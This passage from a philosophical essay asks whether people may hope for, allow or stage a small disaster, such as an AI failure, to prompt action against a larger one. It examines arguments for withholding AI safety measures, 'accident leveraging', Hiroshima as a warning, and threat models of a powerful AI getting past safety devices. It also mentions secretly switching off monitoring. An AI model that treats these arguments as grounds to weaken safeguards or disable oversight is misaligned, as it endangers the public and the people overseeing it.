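Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who helped design the market, says the senators were wrong to think people would bet on individual attacks. He writes in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* that nobody from Congress asked his team whether the accusation was true or whether the team could drop the most offensive parts. But he also recalls that a sample screen on the market's website used the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as colourful examples, so the senators had some excuse for their mistake.

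The project was cancelled even though DARPA wanted to find out whether such markets could predict terrorist attacks and so help prevent them. Individual bets would also have been limited to a few tens of dollars, hardly enough to make an ordinary trader hope for an attack.

The critics may have objected to more than the traders' desires. In its news release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), DARPA raised the possibility that enemies could manipulate the market, and asked whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to stop attacks. A trader who correctly foresaw an attack would lose her bet if the government prevented it, so the market would have given her a small reason to hope that prevention failed. The Senate had also already voted to cut off money for the office that ran the project, because of privacy worries about a different programme. The case shows how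 quickly talk of profiting from deaths can end a plan that already has opponents, though such talk might not have been enough by itself.

### A wish for destruction

Some people like the idea of disaster. For *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux asked people how far they agreed, for example, that society should burn to the ground or that they get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries. Those who agreed more strongly were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians of either party, apparently out of anger at the political system as a whole.

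One of the statements describes a fantasy in which a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Someone who agrees with it wants the destruction partly for what comes afterwards, so caring about consequences is not enough to distinguish a hope for a warning disaster from a need for chaos.

The two differ in what they want the disaster to achieve. A person with an instrumental preference for a warning disaster wants the existing society to survive, so she should want the smallest disaster that would bring the laws, and no disaster at all if parliament would pass them without one. Someone who wants to see the institutions burn would be disappointed by laws that saved them, and might find a larger disaster more satisfying than a smaller one.

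There is no good reason to assume that people who hope for an AI warning disaster have a need for chaos. But a stranger who hears only that somebody hopes for a blackout cannot tell whether that person wants a warning or wants chaos, and may assume the latter.

### What the hope may do to the person who holds it

A public prediction of disaster is a little like one of Mr Green's bonds, except that the gain is in reputation rather than money. If critics have mocked a campaigner for years, a blackout would prove her right, and she may find it hard to tell her wish for vindication from her wish for better laws. Direct evidence that this happens is lacking, but research on forecasters offers some related findings. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from nearly 300 experts over about two decades. Those who turned out to be wrong often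 insisted that they had almost been right, or that the event would still happen. Experts care about their record, but wanting people to die to confirm a forecast is much worse than defending one that failed.

Hoping for a disaster could also make someone too ready to believe that it would help. The evidence for this also comes from a different setting. In an experiment published in 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done. Someone who wants to believe that disasters serve as warnings could make the same mistake by remembering the *Titanic* and overlooking the *Doña Paz*.

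A modest bias could reverse the conclusion. Suppose a larger catastrophe would kill a million people, and the response to a disaster that kills 30,000 will raise or lower the risk of it by 5 percentage points. If the response has a 70 per cent chance of helping, on a fair reading of history, the disaster kills 10,000 more people than it saves on average. If hope raises the estimate to 85 per cent, the disaster seems to save 5,000 more than it kills. The bias can also run the other way, because someone who finds the hope repugnant has a motive to dismiss good evidence, such as South Korea's reforms after MERS.

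The claim that hoping reduces effort is weaker. Elmore's complaint that it distracts campaigners rests on experience, not measurement. The nearest research may be a study of German university graduates by Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer (2002). Graduates who often daydreamed about getting a good job sent out fewer applications and received fewer offers over the next two years, while those who expected to get one did better. Daydreaming about the public finally recognizing the danger might have a similar effect. But the graduates were imagining something their own work could bring about, and the daydreams may not have caused them to apply less.

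Believing that governments will act only after a disaster could do more damage than hoping for one, because it gives people a reason to stop lobbying, even if they dread the disaster. If enough people stop, governments will come under less pressure to act beforehand, which makes the belief more likely to come true. People who expect a disaster might instead work harder on draft laws for the aftermath, which would be useful but would not prevent the first disaster.

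The danger to credibility has the most evidence, though nearly all of it is indirect: the blame for Mr Green, the distrust of people who would push the stranger, and the fate of the Policy Analysis Market. Gilman's reading of the executive's remark to Russell is a more direct example, because it treated one man's ranking of disasters as a whole industry's hope. Even a speaker who carefully says only that one disaster would be less bad than another may be heard as hoping for it.

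Voicing such a hope would do a campaigner the most harm just after a disaster. If she had publicly hoped for a blackout, she would have to persuade ministers to pass her law while newspapers printed her words beside photographs of the dead. Her opponents might accuse her of being pleased, or even suggest that her side was involved. If she were one of the few people with a workable plan, her loss of credibility could reduce the chance of a good response, which was the benefit that was supposed to justify her hope.

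### Costly or wrong?

People sometimes blame those who do no harm, so their blame cannot settle whether the hope is wrong. Participants disapproved of an investor who bet on a falling share price, though such investors can do good by exposing fraud. People who rejected the trapdoor sacrifice received more trust than their behaviour justified.

Everett and colleagues suggest that people evolved to prefer partners who refuse to harm others, even when the harm would benefit more people, because such partners are safer to depend on. If so, people might feel uneasy about a hope for useful deaths whether or not the hope was wrong. Somebody who believes in moral constraints could answer that the explanation supports her view, because people want partners who will not use them, and the victims of the blackout were complaining about being used. The experiments are consistent both with her view and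 with the view that the unease is not evidence of a wrong.

The hope's harmful effects can still give a person a moral reason to resist it, even if Sher is right that private thoughts wrong nobody. Keeping quiet about the hope protects their credibility but does not stop it from biasing their judgement or weakening their effort. These two effects matter most in the head of an AI company, who would do well to have safety decisions checked by someone who does not share the hope.

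## May anyone allow or cause a small disaster to prevent a larger one?

Withholding a safety measure might kill people, whereas merely hoping for a disaster does not. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025) that making AI safer could be dangerous, because a safer system may become more powerful before it first goes badly wrong. If they are right, there is a case for letting the smaller disaster happen.

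### The doomed rock climber

In one thought experiment, a climber is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. The bystander should refuse, because she will break a few bones if she falls now but die if she falls from much higher.

The argument about AI has four premises:

1. Certain Failure: an AI safety failure will occur.
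2. Getting Worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails if people provide safety measures than if they do not.
4. Common Decency: people should not do something if they expect it to make things go worse.

Together, these premises imply that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so even the smaller disaster would kill more people than the lower estimate of Chernobyl's death toll. They offer the argument as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise is false. They exempt ordinary precautions, because sterilising surgical instruments does not make the instruments more dangerous later, and locking a door does not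 create more powerful burglars.

Some evidence supports the Comparison premise. Companies train chatbots by asking people to rate answers and adjusting the system towards the ones they prefer. Sterri and Skjelbred note in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques, developed partly for safety, have arguably been crucial to making AI useful enough to sell. The income then helps pay for more powerful systems.

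Other safety measures would slow or stop AI development. A commenter on *AI Safety* at LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objects that safety advocates mainly want a pause or a halt, which is more like persuading the climber to come down than handing her chalk. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their reasoning might support a ban on some research, so the argument counts only against measures that help developers continue.

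Another commenter praised the argument but observed that companies seem to be rushing ahead even without a promising way to control what they build. If so, withholding better methods of control will not stop them from building something that could cause a larger disaster.

### Could safety improve faster than the danger grows?

An optimist can deny that a failure is certain, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait gives AI more time to become powerful before the next one. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt that it can, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as an inspector, a programmer or an off switch. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. Even if AI helped to improve safety as quickly as it became more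 dangerous, the balance would fluctuate, and the danger would sometimes exceed what safeguards could handle.

These are reasons to think a failure is likely, but they do not make it certain. If the chance of a failure is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one over a century is about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance never reaches 2 per cent, however long people wait. We cannot tell from the dartboard comparison which of these is closer to the truth.

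Even when the larger disaster is uncertain, safety work can raise expected deaths. Suppose that without a safety measure, an AI system is certain to fail and kill 10,000 people. With the measure, the chance of failure falls to 50 per cent, but a failure would involve a more powerful system and kill 1 million. The measure raises expected deaths from 10,000 to 500,000. If the later failure would kill only 15,000 people, the measure lowers expected deaths to 7,500. The case for the measure therefore depends on how much the damage increases with the system's power, which nobody has measured.

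It may also be possible to limit the damage a disaster does. Cappelen and colleagues accept that developing a treatment would make sense if an AI system were about to infect someone with a deadly virus. They also accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, because the climber could grab them while falling. But they think that limiting damage faces the same obstacles as preventing it, and that some damage is irreversible.

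They add that a measure can do harm by making the time of a failure less predictable. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If a measure makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average date stays the same, but the average damage rises to 125 units. But if the measure also halved the damage, the average would be 62.5 units, and the measure would be well worth having.

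### What happens after the first fall

The argument's biggest weakness is its focus on the first failure. A low fall ends the climb, but an AI failure that killed 10,000 people might not end the development of AI. Suppose an AI system will kill 10,000 people in 2030 unless somebody prevents it, and a more powerful system will kill 10 million in 2040 either way. Preventing the 2030 disaster would save 10,000 people and harm nobody, even though the first failure would then be the one in 2040, which is a thousand times deadlier.

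Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier but lowers total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. They agree that you should save the village.

They reply that AI is different because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen whatever people do. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, or a good safety record might attract investors and bring the final catastrophe forward. Both are possible, but in the first case the village's disaster is useful because people respond to it, not because a low fall is better than a high one. The case for withholding safety then depends on the same political forecast as the executive's "best case".

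Someone might also object that a more serious first failure would teach people more. Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies to every climb, so a climber who never gets any chalk will never fall far. That is true only if she cannot climb higher without chalk. In a footnote, they consider the possibility that a severe failure would end the climbing forever but a mild one would not. They find this rather naive but admit they have no decisive argument against it. If it is true, withholding safety measures could cause a disaster that kills thousands of people and is still too small to serve as a warning.

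The Common Decency premise is also more questionable than it seems. The bystander who refuses the climber chalk protects the climber herself, but most people who died in an AI disaster in 2030 would not be among those saved in 2040. A policy of withholding safety would therefore sacrifice some people for others.

An AI company also differs from the bystander with the bag of chalk because it builds the system that does the damage. If a car manufacturer left out the brakes so that early crashes would make the public distrust cars, it would wrong the people who died in those crashes, even if that distrust saved more lives later. Cappelen and colleagues know that some moral philosophers reject the premise as a general rule, but think it "a bit desperate" to avoid the argument's conclusion that way. Rejecting the premise is a reasonable reply, though, when the people at risk have a right to the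 company's protection.

### Disasters that might not be worth preventing

Thinking about Covid had led stecas to a similar conclusion in June 2020. In *The Case for Inspiring Disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stecas argued that some disasters may not be worth preventing, because the response to them makes extinction less likely.

The post includes a simple mathematical model in which two kinds of disaster strike at random. Terminal disasters end humanity, and endurable ones don't. If an endurable disaster is severe enough, people respond in a way that makes both kinds rarer. When stecas simulated the model, civilisations that began with more frequent endurable disasters survived much longer on average.

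The assumptions make this result almost inevitable. With stecas's settings, about 37 per cent of endurable disasters are severe enough to prompt a useful response, and none makes matters worse. The model measures only how long humanity survives, so it does not count the deaths these disasters cause. When a commenter pointed out that a catastrophe could leave humanity weaker, stecas agreed that large disasters can lead to others, as the First World War helped to cause the Second.

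stecas suggested, while calling the examples highly speculative, that work to prevent pandemic flu or safety failures in self-driving cars might do more harm than good. The original title led some readers to think that the post was urging people to inspire disasters, so stecas changed it, and said that nobody should cause one on purpose.

But not preventing a disaster is very different when people are relying on you to prevent it. A health official abandons everyone she is supposed to protect if she receives samples of a dangerous new strain and leaves them untested because she thinks the country needs a lesson. A scientist who stops studying flu in order to study asteroids may also fail to prevent an outbreak, but nobody was relying on her to prevent it.

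### Using accidents to win a ban

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety device stops it. Because the city survives, nobody halts AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the device and destroys humanity.

They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden drawback, since it may lower the chance that governments ban research into more powerful AI. But they don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen. A single accident might barely change the chance of a ban, and preventing it would save its victims. They propose accident leveraging, which means working to ensure that an accident or a near miss leads to a ban.

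Sterri and Skjelbred also want a lasting ban but object to this way of pursuing it. They describe the strategy as allowing accidents and then using them, and doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for a distant benefit that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work, since companies can explain away a small accident, a very large one may come too late, and the most dangerous systems may cause no accident until they are powerful enough to win.

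Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied in December 2025 that nothing in their proposal supports causing accidents. When an accident happens, they want people to work very hard to use it to bring about a ban. They point out that everybody allows accidents in a broad sense, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In the morally relevant sense, they say, a person typically allows an accident if others would ordinarily expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it. They think accident leveraging does not involve allowing accidents in this sense, even if it makes them more likely.

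This is a good answer for an outside campaigner. Suppose an AI accident that would kill 30,000 people has a 20 per cent chance of happening. A foundation could pay for safety research that would cut the chance to 15 per cent, saving 1,500 lives on average. Or it could pay lawyers to draft a treaty, which would raise from 10 to 20 per cent the chance that such an accident led to a ban. If a ban would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, paying the lawyers would save 1.6 million lives on average. A foundation that chose the lawyers would not have let 1,500 people die in the way an engineer does if she finds a flaw and keeps quiet.

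Still, the foundation would have an awkward interest in an accident happening. If somebody else's research halved the chance of one, the foundation's treaty would save only half as many lives on average. This is less of a problem if the lawyers also plan to use near misses and convincing demonstrations.

The case for allowing or causing a small disaster is much weaker for people whose job is to prevent accidents. *AI Survival Stories* compares two ways of regulating AI. Under a licensing system, a company must show that its product is safe before releasing it. Under a liability system, the company can release the product but must pay for any harm. Cappelen and colleagues write that supporters of accident leveraging may have reason to prefer liability because it is less likely to prevent accidents.

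A minister might reasonably prefer liability to licensing, for example because it is hard to judge a product before anyone has used it. But if she rejected licensing because it would prevent too many accidents, she would be allowing accidents in any ordinary sense, since the public expects her to protect it and she would have deliberately chosen the weaker protection.

She might reply that she did not know of any particular accident that licensing would prevent. But a water company manager who cancels safety tests does not know which customers will fall ill either. If he does not count as allowing their illnesses in the morally relevant sense, that sense is too narrow. So the paper's defence succeeds for accident leveraging as defined there, but not for its suggestion about regulation.

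#### Who can use an accident?

Sterri and Skjelbred also think, mainly for reasons of credibility, that it is hard to use an accident convincingly if you did nothing to prevent it. After an accident, a campaigner who had warned about a fault and asked for it to be fixed could say that the company had ignored her, but one who had privately welcomed weak rules could not honestly say this, and a journalist might discover that she had welcomed them.

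Philosophers say that people can lose the standing to blame others for a wrong if they took part in it themselves. A minister who had blocked licensing in the hope of an accident would lack the standing to denounce the company that caused one. Her proposed ban might still be the right policy, because her hypocrisy would not weaken the argument for it, but bereaved families could reasonably demand that someone else make that argument.

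To get around the problem, some people could let the harm happen while others, with clean records, campaigned afterwards. Sterri and Skjelbred consider this division of labour for their own proposal, and ask whether anyone could organise it without the plan becoming public and defeating itself. Even if the plan stayed secret, campaigners who had agreed to it would share responsibility for the harm.

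Their own proposal is to use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. In the short run, they say, this might mean supporting faster automation and opposing measures that soften its effects. They admit this is ethically dubious but consider it less bad than allowing accidents, since society ordinarily lets firms replace workers with machines. They also acknowledge that mass unemployment could lead to authoritarian government or give more skilled people a reason to misuse AI.

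Opposing help for unemployed people so that they become angry enough to be useful is open to much the same complaint that the victims of a warning disaster could make, although losing a job is far less serious than dying. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also doubt that this strategy would work. They know of no case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automating a whole field, though they note that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Angry American workers would also have little influence over AI policy in China.

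### Killing and letting die

Most people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die. The British philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference with two rescues. In the first, a driver hurrying to save five people from the rising tide has to leave another person to drown elsewhere. In the second, the driver can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road. One person dies and five are saved in both cases, but Foot thought that only the first rescue was permissible. Her reason was that people's right not to be harmed is usually stronger than their right to be helped.

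The American philosopher James Rachels replied with a case about two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in intending to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Foot's supporters can answer that the difference may matter in other cases even if it doesn't in this one.

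Someone who lets a disaster happen because it will be a useful warning has a better motive than Jones, but like him, she could easily help and chooses not to because the deaths serve her purpose. Foot's first driver does not want anybody to drown, and he leaves one person behind only because he cannot be in two places. The difference between killing and letting die therefore excuses people who allow a disaster on purpose less than it excuses people who are busy preventing another one.

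People can also easily mistake causing a disaster for allowing one. The American moral philosopher Jeff McMahan has argued that when someone removes a protection, it matters who provided it. A man who has been holding back a flood with his own hands and walks away may only be letting the flood happen, but if he knocks down a barrier that other people built, he floods the town. On this view, a safety researcher who resigns from an AI company lets any later accident happen, while an employee who secretly switches off the company's monitoring system helps to cause any accident that results. A company that releases a dangerous system without safeguards has created the danger, so it cannot claim merely to have allowed the accident.

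### When enough lives are at stake

Many people who believe in a moral constraint against killing do not think it is absolute. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who made constraints central to his political theory, left open whether people might break them to avert "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists believe that they may. On their view, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five, but it becomes permissible, or even required, when enough lives are at stake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore is one of the best-known defenders of this view.

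Suppose someone thinks that killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 1,000 others. She could support a disaster that killed 30,000 people only if it saved at least 30 million. If the larger catastrophe would kill 10 million, she would have to refuse even if the smaller disaster were certain to prevent it. A utilitarian would accept the smaller disaster if it lowered the risk of the larger one by more than 0.3 percentage points.

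If the larger catastrophe would kill everyone, her answer depends on whether she counts expected lives. A disaster that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million people on average, which is well above her threshold. But there is a 99% chance that it makes no difference to whether humanity survives. If she requires near-certainty that killing will save the larger number, she has to refuse.

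If a threshold deontologist counted expected lives, little would remain of her constraint against killing. With eight billion lives at stake, she could kill an innocent person whenever she thought it would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 8 million. A man who believed that a particular scientist had a tiny chance of causing the end of the world would be permitted to murder her. To avoid this, a threshold deontologist must require strong evidence as well as a large number of lives at stake, and must forbid killing while there is another way to prevent the catastrophe.

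Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, objects that any threshold produces strange results. If the threshold is 1,000, killing one person to save 999 is wrong, but it becomes permissible if one more person wanders into danger. Someone who wanted to save the 999 could push another person into danger to make the killing permissible. Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, as many moral boundaries are, and that nobody may endanger people in order to reach it. The objection makes an exact number hard to defend, but it does not show that preventing one death is as good a reason to kill as preventing a billion.

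Many of these philosophers would set a lower threshold for allowing a death than for causing one. An official with only one team of investigators might be right to assign them to a far larger threat and leave a minor accident unexamined, but it would be wrong for her to arrange the minor accident.

### Hiroshima as a warning

In 1945, some of the people who built the atomic bomb and planned its use argued that killing people with it would help prevent a worse war. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, sat on the committee that advised Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war. In a February 1947 letter to the broadcaster Raymond Swing, Stimson recalled that one of Conant's main reasons for using the bomb was that this was the only way to awaken the world to the need to abolish war altogether. Conant had told him that no demonstration could take the place of actual use and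 its horrible results.

Like Russell's account of the executive, this is second-hand, and Stimson wrote it after the event. A letter from the time shows that at least one scientist thought similarly. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard was collecting signatures for a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first publicly offering terms of surrender. Edward Teller, who later led the campaign to build the hydrogen bomb, declined to sign. He wrote to Szilard that their only hope was to get the facts before the public, which might convince everyone that the next war would be fatal. For that purpose, he said, "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

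Teller also wrote that having worked on the bomb did not give scientists the right to decide how to use it. He later said that the United States should have demonstrated it first.

The physicist James Franck led a group of scientists in Chicago who disagreed with Conant's reasoning. In June 1945, before anyone had tested the bomb, they sent Stimson a report proposing to demonstrate it in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. They predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control harder, because other countries would find it difficult to trust a nation that had secretly prepared such a weapon, suddenly used it, and then asked everyone to give it up. Their argument resembles Sterri and Skjelbred's point about accidents, though the Franck group applied it to people who had caused the harm themselves.

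A few days later, a panel of four leading physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told the government that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. Other officials worried that the bomb might fail during a demonstration, or that Japan might move prisoners of war to the site. The panel also reported that scientists disagreed. Some feared that using the bomb would spoil later negotiations, while others thought it would improve international prospects. The panel leaned towards the second view.

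The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year. Their official purpose was to make Japan surrender, and Stimson publicly defended the decision as a way to end the war and save lives, so the bombings were not simply a warning disaster. But Conant's argument can be judged separately, as a reason for killing people that would have applied even if Japan had been about to surrender.

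On that argument, the deaths were part of what made the warning effective, so anyone who accepts the doctrine of double effect will find causing them especially hard to justify. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher who opposed Oxford's decision to give President Truman an honorary degree in 1956, thought that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to an end was always murder, however many lives it saved.

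A threshold deontologist would have to ask how much the warning was likely to achieve. Suppose a future nuclear war would have killed 100 million people. If killing is permissible only when it saves a thousand times as many people as it kills, the bombings would have failed that standard even if they had made the war impossible. If saving a hundred times as many is enough, and expected lives count, the bombings would have had to lower the risk of the war by between 11 and 21 percentage points more than a demonstration would have. A demonstration might have achieved much of the same effect without the deaths. Nobody in 1945 had the evidence to estimate the difference.

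The world did not abolish war. In 1946, the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and the negotiations failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The Korean War began the following year and killed more than 2 million people. By the mid-1980s, the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons. The Franck group had predicted the arms race well, and Conant's hopes looked badly misplaced.

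Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Photographs and survivors' accounts may have helped create a taboo that a test in a desert would not have produced. Without that taboo, an American or Soviet leader might have used the bomb later, in Korea or Berlin, when both sides had larger arsenals. The countries may also have held back because they feared retaliation, and several times they avoided disaster partly through luck. We can't tell which explanation is right because we can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without Hiroshima.

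The 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific provide a little evidence about what a demonstration might have done. That July, the United States exploded two atomic bombs among empty warships, with journalists and foreign observers watching. The first missed its target by more than 600 metres and sank only five ships, and many spectators were disappointed. That fits Conant's view that a demonstration would be too weak. But these spectators were comparing the explosion with the destruction of a city, which an audience in 1945, before Hiroshima was bombed, could not have done.

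Even knowing the consequences would not settle whether the argument was a good reason to drop the bomb. Anscombe could still say that the people of Hiroshima were murdered, even if the taboo did prevent a nuclear war. If the bombings made the arms race worse, Conant could argue that his forecast had been reasonable when he made it.

### Staging an AI disaster

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who has compiled lists of past AI failures, argues against deliberately causing such failures as a warning. He thinks this would probably not work, because AI systems have been failing for decades and developers have generally fixed the fault and carried on. Surviving a disaster can even make people less worried, because they may take it as a sign that they will survive the next one. He compares this effect to inoculation, since a small disaster makes people resistant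 to concern about AI much as a small dose of a disease helps the body resist a larger one.

A commenter on stecas' post uses vaccination to make the opposite point to Yampolskiy's, that a mild case of something bad can teach people to protect themselves. Both effects occur. MERS left South Korea better prepared, while harmless near misses with hurricanes often make people less careful. Yampolskiy's comparison therefore shows that people planning a staged disaster could not count on getting the reaction they wanted, but it does not prove that the plan would fail.

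The plotters would also face problems that do not arise with a real accident. Like a faked accident, a staged one would work only until somebody exposed it. Tan thinks that only a severe warning could lead regulators to slow a race, so plotters who agreed would worry that 1,000 deaths might be too few and would have a reason to kill more people. If they used a dangerous AI system or a virus, they might be unable to stop it once it had killed as many as they planned.

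A threshold deontologist who would permit killing to prevent extinction would still require good evidence that the plan would work and that nothing less harmful would. People planning a small disaster could not get that evidence by showing their plan to independent experts, because a responsible expert would report them to the police.

The comparison with a vaccine also fails because of who takes the risk. Researchers test a vaccine on volunteers to find a safe dose, and a patient who accepts the small risk of an injection gets the protection. A staged disaster would have no trial, its victims would not have volunteered, and the people it killed would get no protection.
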